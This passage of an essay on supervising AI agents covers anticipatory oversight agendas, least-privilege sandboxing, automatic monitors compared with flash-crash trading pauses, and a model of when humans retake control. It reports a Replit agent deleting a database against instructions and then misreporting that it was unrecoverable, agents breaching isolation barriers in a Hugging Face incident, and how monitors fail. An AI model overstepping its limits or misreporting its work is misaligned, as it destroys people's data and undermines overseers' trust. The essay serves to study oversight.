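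According to The Straits Times, Amodei replied that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique. How well the delay works as a checkpoint depends on the tests people run during it and their willingness to extend it if they find a problem.

### Setting limits beforehand and inspecting afterwards

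Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that approving each action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Their example is a secretary agent that sorts messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. At two minutes each, reviewing 30 items an hour would take all of the head's time.

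Baum and colleagues propose that the head write an agenda before the agent starts. It sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the head reads the record of what the agent did and revises the agenda. They call this anticipatory oversight.

A weekly inspection can reveal patterns that no single action shows. Suppose the secretary agent has a good reason for every meeting it declines, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, most of the requests it declines come from students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Somebody approving the refusals one at a time might never notice this, but a weekly inspection could reveal it. A problem that builds up over weeks also leaves time to correct it.

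Baum and colleagues also require that each revision reach the agent before it does the work that the next inspection will cover. Otherwise the head would judge the new agenda by behaviour the old one produced. This is the ordinary cascade rule, with the agenda as the setpoint.

Anticipatory oversight works less well for actions that nobody can undo. If the agent declines a student's meeting, the head can arrange another, but if it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, inspection comes too late. To prevent the first such mistake, the agenda has to either forbid the action with a limit that the agent can't break or require approval beforehand.

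Written instructions alone do not reliably limit what an agent does. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's working database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. An agent without permission to delete the database could not have done so. Under the principle that security engineers call least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its current task requires, and any extension needs explicit authorisation. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex agents, for example, have no network access by default and can edit files only in their current workspace. Anthropic restricts both file and network access in Claude Code's sandbox, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to either one to get around the limit on the other.

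Barriers of this kind have no supervisory delay, since they block an action as the agent attempts it. But they can fail, as the ones meant to keep OpenAI's agents apart did in the Hugging Face incident.

Companies can also make more actions reversible. The Replit agent wrongly reported that the deleted database could not be recovered. A backup makes such a deletion an inconvenience rather than a disaster. Similarly, if a mail server holds an agent's messages for 30 minutes before sending them, the time to harm for a bad email rises from almost nothing to at least 30 minutes. Few developers describe such measures in public. Shi and DiFranzo found recovery clearly explained in only 2 of their 63 documents.

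Baum and colleagues discuss the objection that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control, since a company might write them to satisfy a regulator and never use them. They reply that their requirements can't prevent this but do make it easier to identify. For example, the agenda must contain reasons as well as rules, and somebody must be able to compare the agent's record with it, so a million machine-readable explanations that no person could get through would not meet the requirements.

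They also accept that regular inspection and revision take a lot of time, and that a person without support will fail at this work even if the software is sound. They say a company that can't meet the requirements for a high-risk system should postpone using it rather than relax the requirements. They hold the person in charge answerable for harm even when nobody was at fault, which gives people a reason to prepare carefully but doesn't undo the harm.

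The limits also have to change as companies learn what an agent can do. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, recommend widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover from them safely. They warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. A company could test detection and recovery by making an agent fail on purpose and timing how long its staff take to notice the failure and repair the damage.

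### An automatic supervisor between agent and person

An automatic supervisor between an agent and a person is useful because it can stop the agent before any person has noticed a problem, so it should respond as fast as possible. An engineer adding a layer to a cascade might instead choose a speed between the other two. For example, an agent that acts every 13 seconds is about 140 times faster than a person who checks every half hour, and a supervisor that acted every two and a half minutes would divide this into two gaps of about 12 times each. But large gaps in speed do no harm in themselves, so reducing them is a poor reason for adding a layer.

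Financial exchanges already use automatic supervisors. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, which regulate US securities and futures markets, jointly investigated the crash and released their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* (2010).

The crash involved a feedback loop between trading programs. A fund manager was using one to sell E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software can trade many times a second, first bought the contracts and then began selling them. Their selling added to the volume, so the fund's program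 sold faster. With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves for about a minute and a half.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to the official account in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and prices began to recover. The pause worked even though the fund's program, which had set off the cycle, went on selling until 2:51. Five seconds was far too short for most people to investigate anything, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting the fast trading long enough for buyers to come back.

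The pause applied only to one product. FOW reports that a second liquidity crisis, or shortage of willing buyers, also started at 2:45. In June the SEC approved a broader rule, described in CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If a stock's price moved by 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for the next five minutes. A five-minute pause is 60 times as long as the CME's and gives people time to look at what has happened. A committee advising the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

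The obvious objection is that the automatic supervisor needs supervision too, and that it may fail together with the layer below. For more than five minutes from 2:44 that afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, ForexLive (2010) reports. A supervisor that relied on those quotes could have been acting on information 20 seconds old, four times the length of the pause that ended the E-Mini's fall. An overload that makes the lower layer dangerous can therefore also leave the layer above without current information, unless the two have separate sources.

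AI systems that monitor agents have a similar weakness if they share the agent's blind spots. Two monitors that each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same errors. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation and the check that people use to judge its work. They found that only 4 of their 63 documents clearly described how independent such checks were. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual result with what the person asked for, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

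Each false alarm from a monitor also adds to the reviewer's queue. Four agents that each act every 13 seconds take about 1,100 actions an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of them and each alert takes two minutes to review, the reviewer is busy 74% of the time and the mean delay is about 8 minutes. At 2.5%, the delay is 26 minutes, and at 3% the reviewer can't keep up. A company that makes its monitor slightly more sensitive could therefore respond to real problems more slowly.

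Supervising a monitor can still be easier than supervising the agents directly. People can test the monitor with planted errors whenever they choose, and repair it before they rely on it. They can also have it pause an agent when the monitor's assessment is uncertain, since an unnecessary pause loses some work but does no lasting damage. This advantage depends on repeating the tests, because a monitor that worked on last year's agents may miss new kinds of error.

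### A model of when to take back control

None of these arrangements specifies how long a person should stay involved after something goes wrong. Yan and colleagues treat that question as an optimisation problem. In their model, a project runs in one of two modes. In one, a person directs the work and decides how much effort to put into checking the AI's contributions. In the other, the AI works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor tries to get good work done while limiting the time people spend, the impact of incidents and the burden of switching between modes.

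An incident is a false claim about the project or an invalid action, and each one makes further incidents more likely for a while. For a single type of incident, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ is a rate of incidents, not of requests. μ is the background rate, e is the checking effort from 0 to 1, and φ is how much an incident at an earlier time tᵢ still adds to the rate. The sum runs over all past incidents. Checking weakens the effect of past incidents but leaves the background rate unchanged. The full model has two types of incident, each of which can also trigger the other.

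In models of this kind, if each incident triggers n more on average and n is below 1, one original incident leads to an average total of 1/(1 − n), including the original. The total is 10 when n is 0.9 and about 1.8 when checking halves n to 0.45. The formula resembles the one for the reviewer's queue, and the two effects can occur together because reviewers also receive a burst of requests when incidents cluster.

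Logs of real agents give some evidence that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues studied 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of a different benchmark. In both sets, a model that used earlier incidents predicted new ones better than a model that ignored them. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and the coding data they held back for testing contained only 52 incidents.

They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find a good policy in simulation. Under the learned policy, the person tended to take control after incidents and hand it back after a quiet period. When the AI started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 if the person never took over. When the person started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 if the person never handed over. Higher scores are better, so switching control beat leaving it with either one, though the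 size of the gain depends on the penalties they chose.

The best amount of supervision changed greatly with those costs and with how strongly incidents triggered each other. These are the results when the AI started in charge:

| Change to the simulation | Share of time under human control |
|---|---|
| Incidents trigger each other half as strongly | 0.9% |
| No change | 46.4% |
| Incidents trigger each other 1.5 times as strongly | 73.6% |
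| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% |

The model's least realistic assumption is that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that with slow detection, incidents could accumulate before anyone took over, which might make it worthwhile to keep a person in control for longer. In the experiment with silent defects, people missed most of them even while checking, so the simulated shares of human time could be too low for work with many hidden errors.

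The supervisor in the model also has no emergency stop and can choose only how likely a takeover is at each moment. At an average rate of one takeover per five minutes, for instance, there is a 37% chance of waiting longer than five minutes. Checking doesn't change how severe each incident is, so the model can't show the value of preventing one irreversible mistake. It is most relevant to long projects with many small, visible errors, where the question is how to use limited human attention.

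### Delay, reviewer capacity or reversibility

The proposals differ on what limits supervision. If agents always wait for approval, delay does little harm, and the limit is how many requests people can read properly. Baum and colleagues' method needs much less attention while the agent is working, but is safe only if people can undo the agent's mistakes or have blocked the irreversible ones in advance. An automatic supervisor is worth adding mainly when delay is the problem, because it responds before a person could.

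What limits supervision differs from case to case. The company that doubled its output had too few reviewers, if the extra code changes needed human review at all. Once the Replit agent had begun the deletion, a faster reviewer would have been little help. A restriction on deleting would have prevented it, and a backup could reverse it. In the Hugging Face incident, more approvers would not have helped, because the agents weren't asking for approval. Most of the delay was in noticing, and an automatic alarm that worked on the first day would have left almost three days to stop the agents before the break-in.
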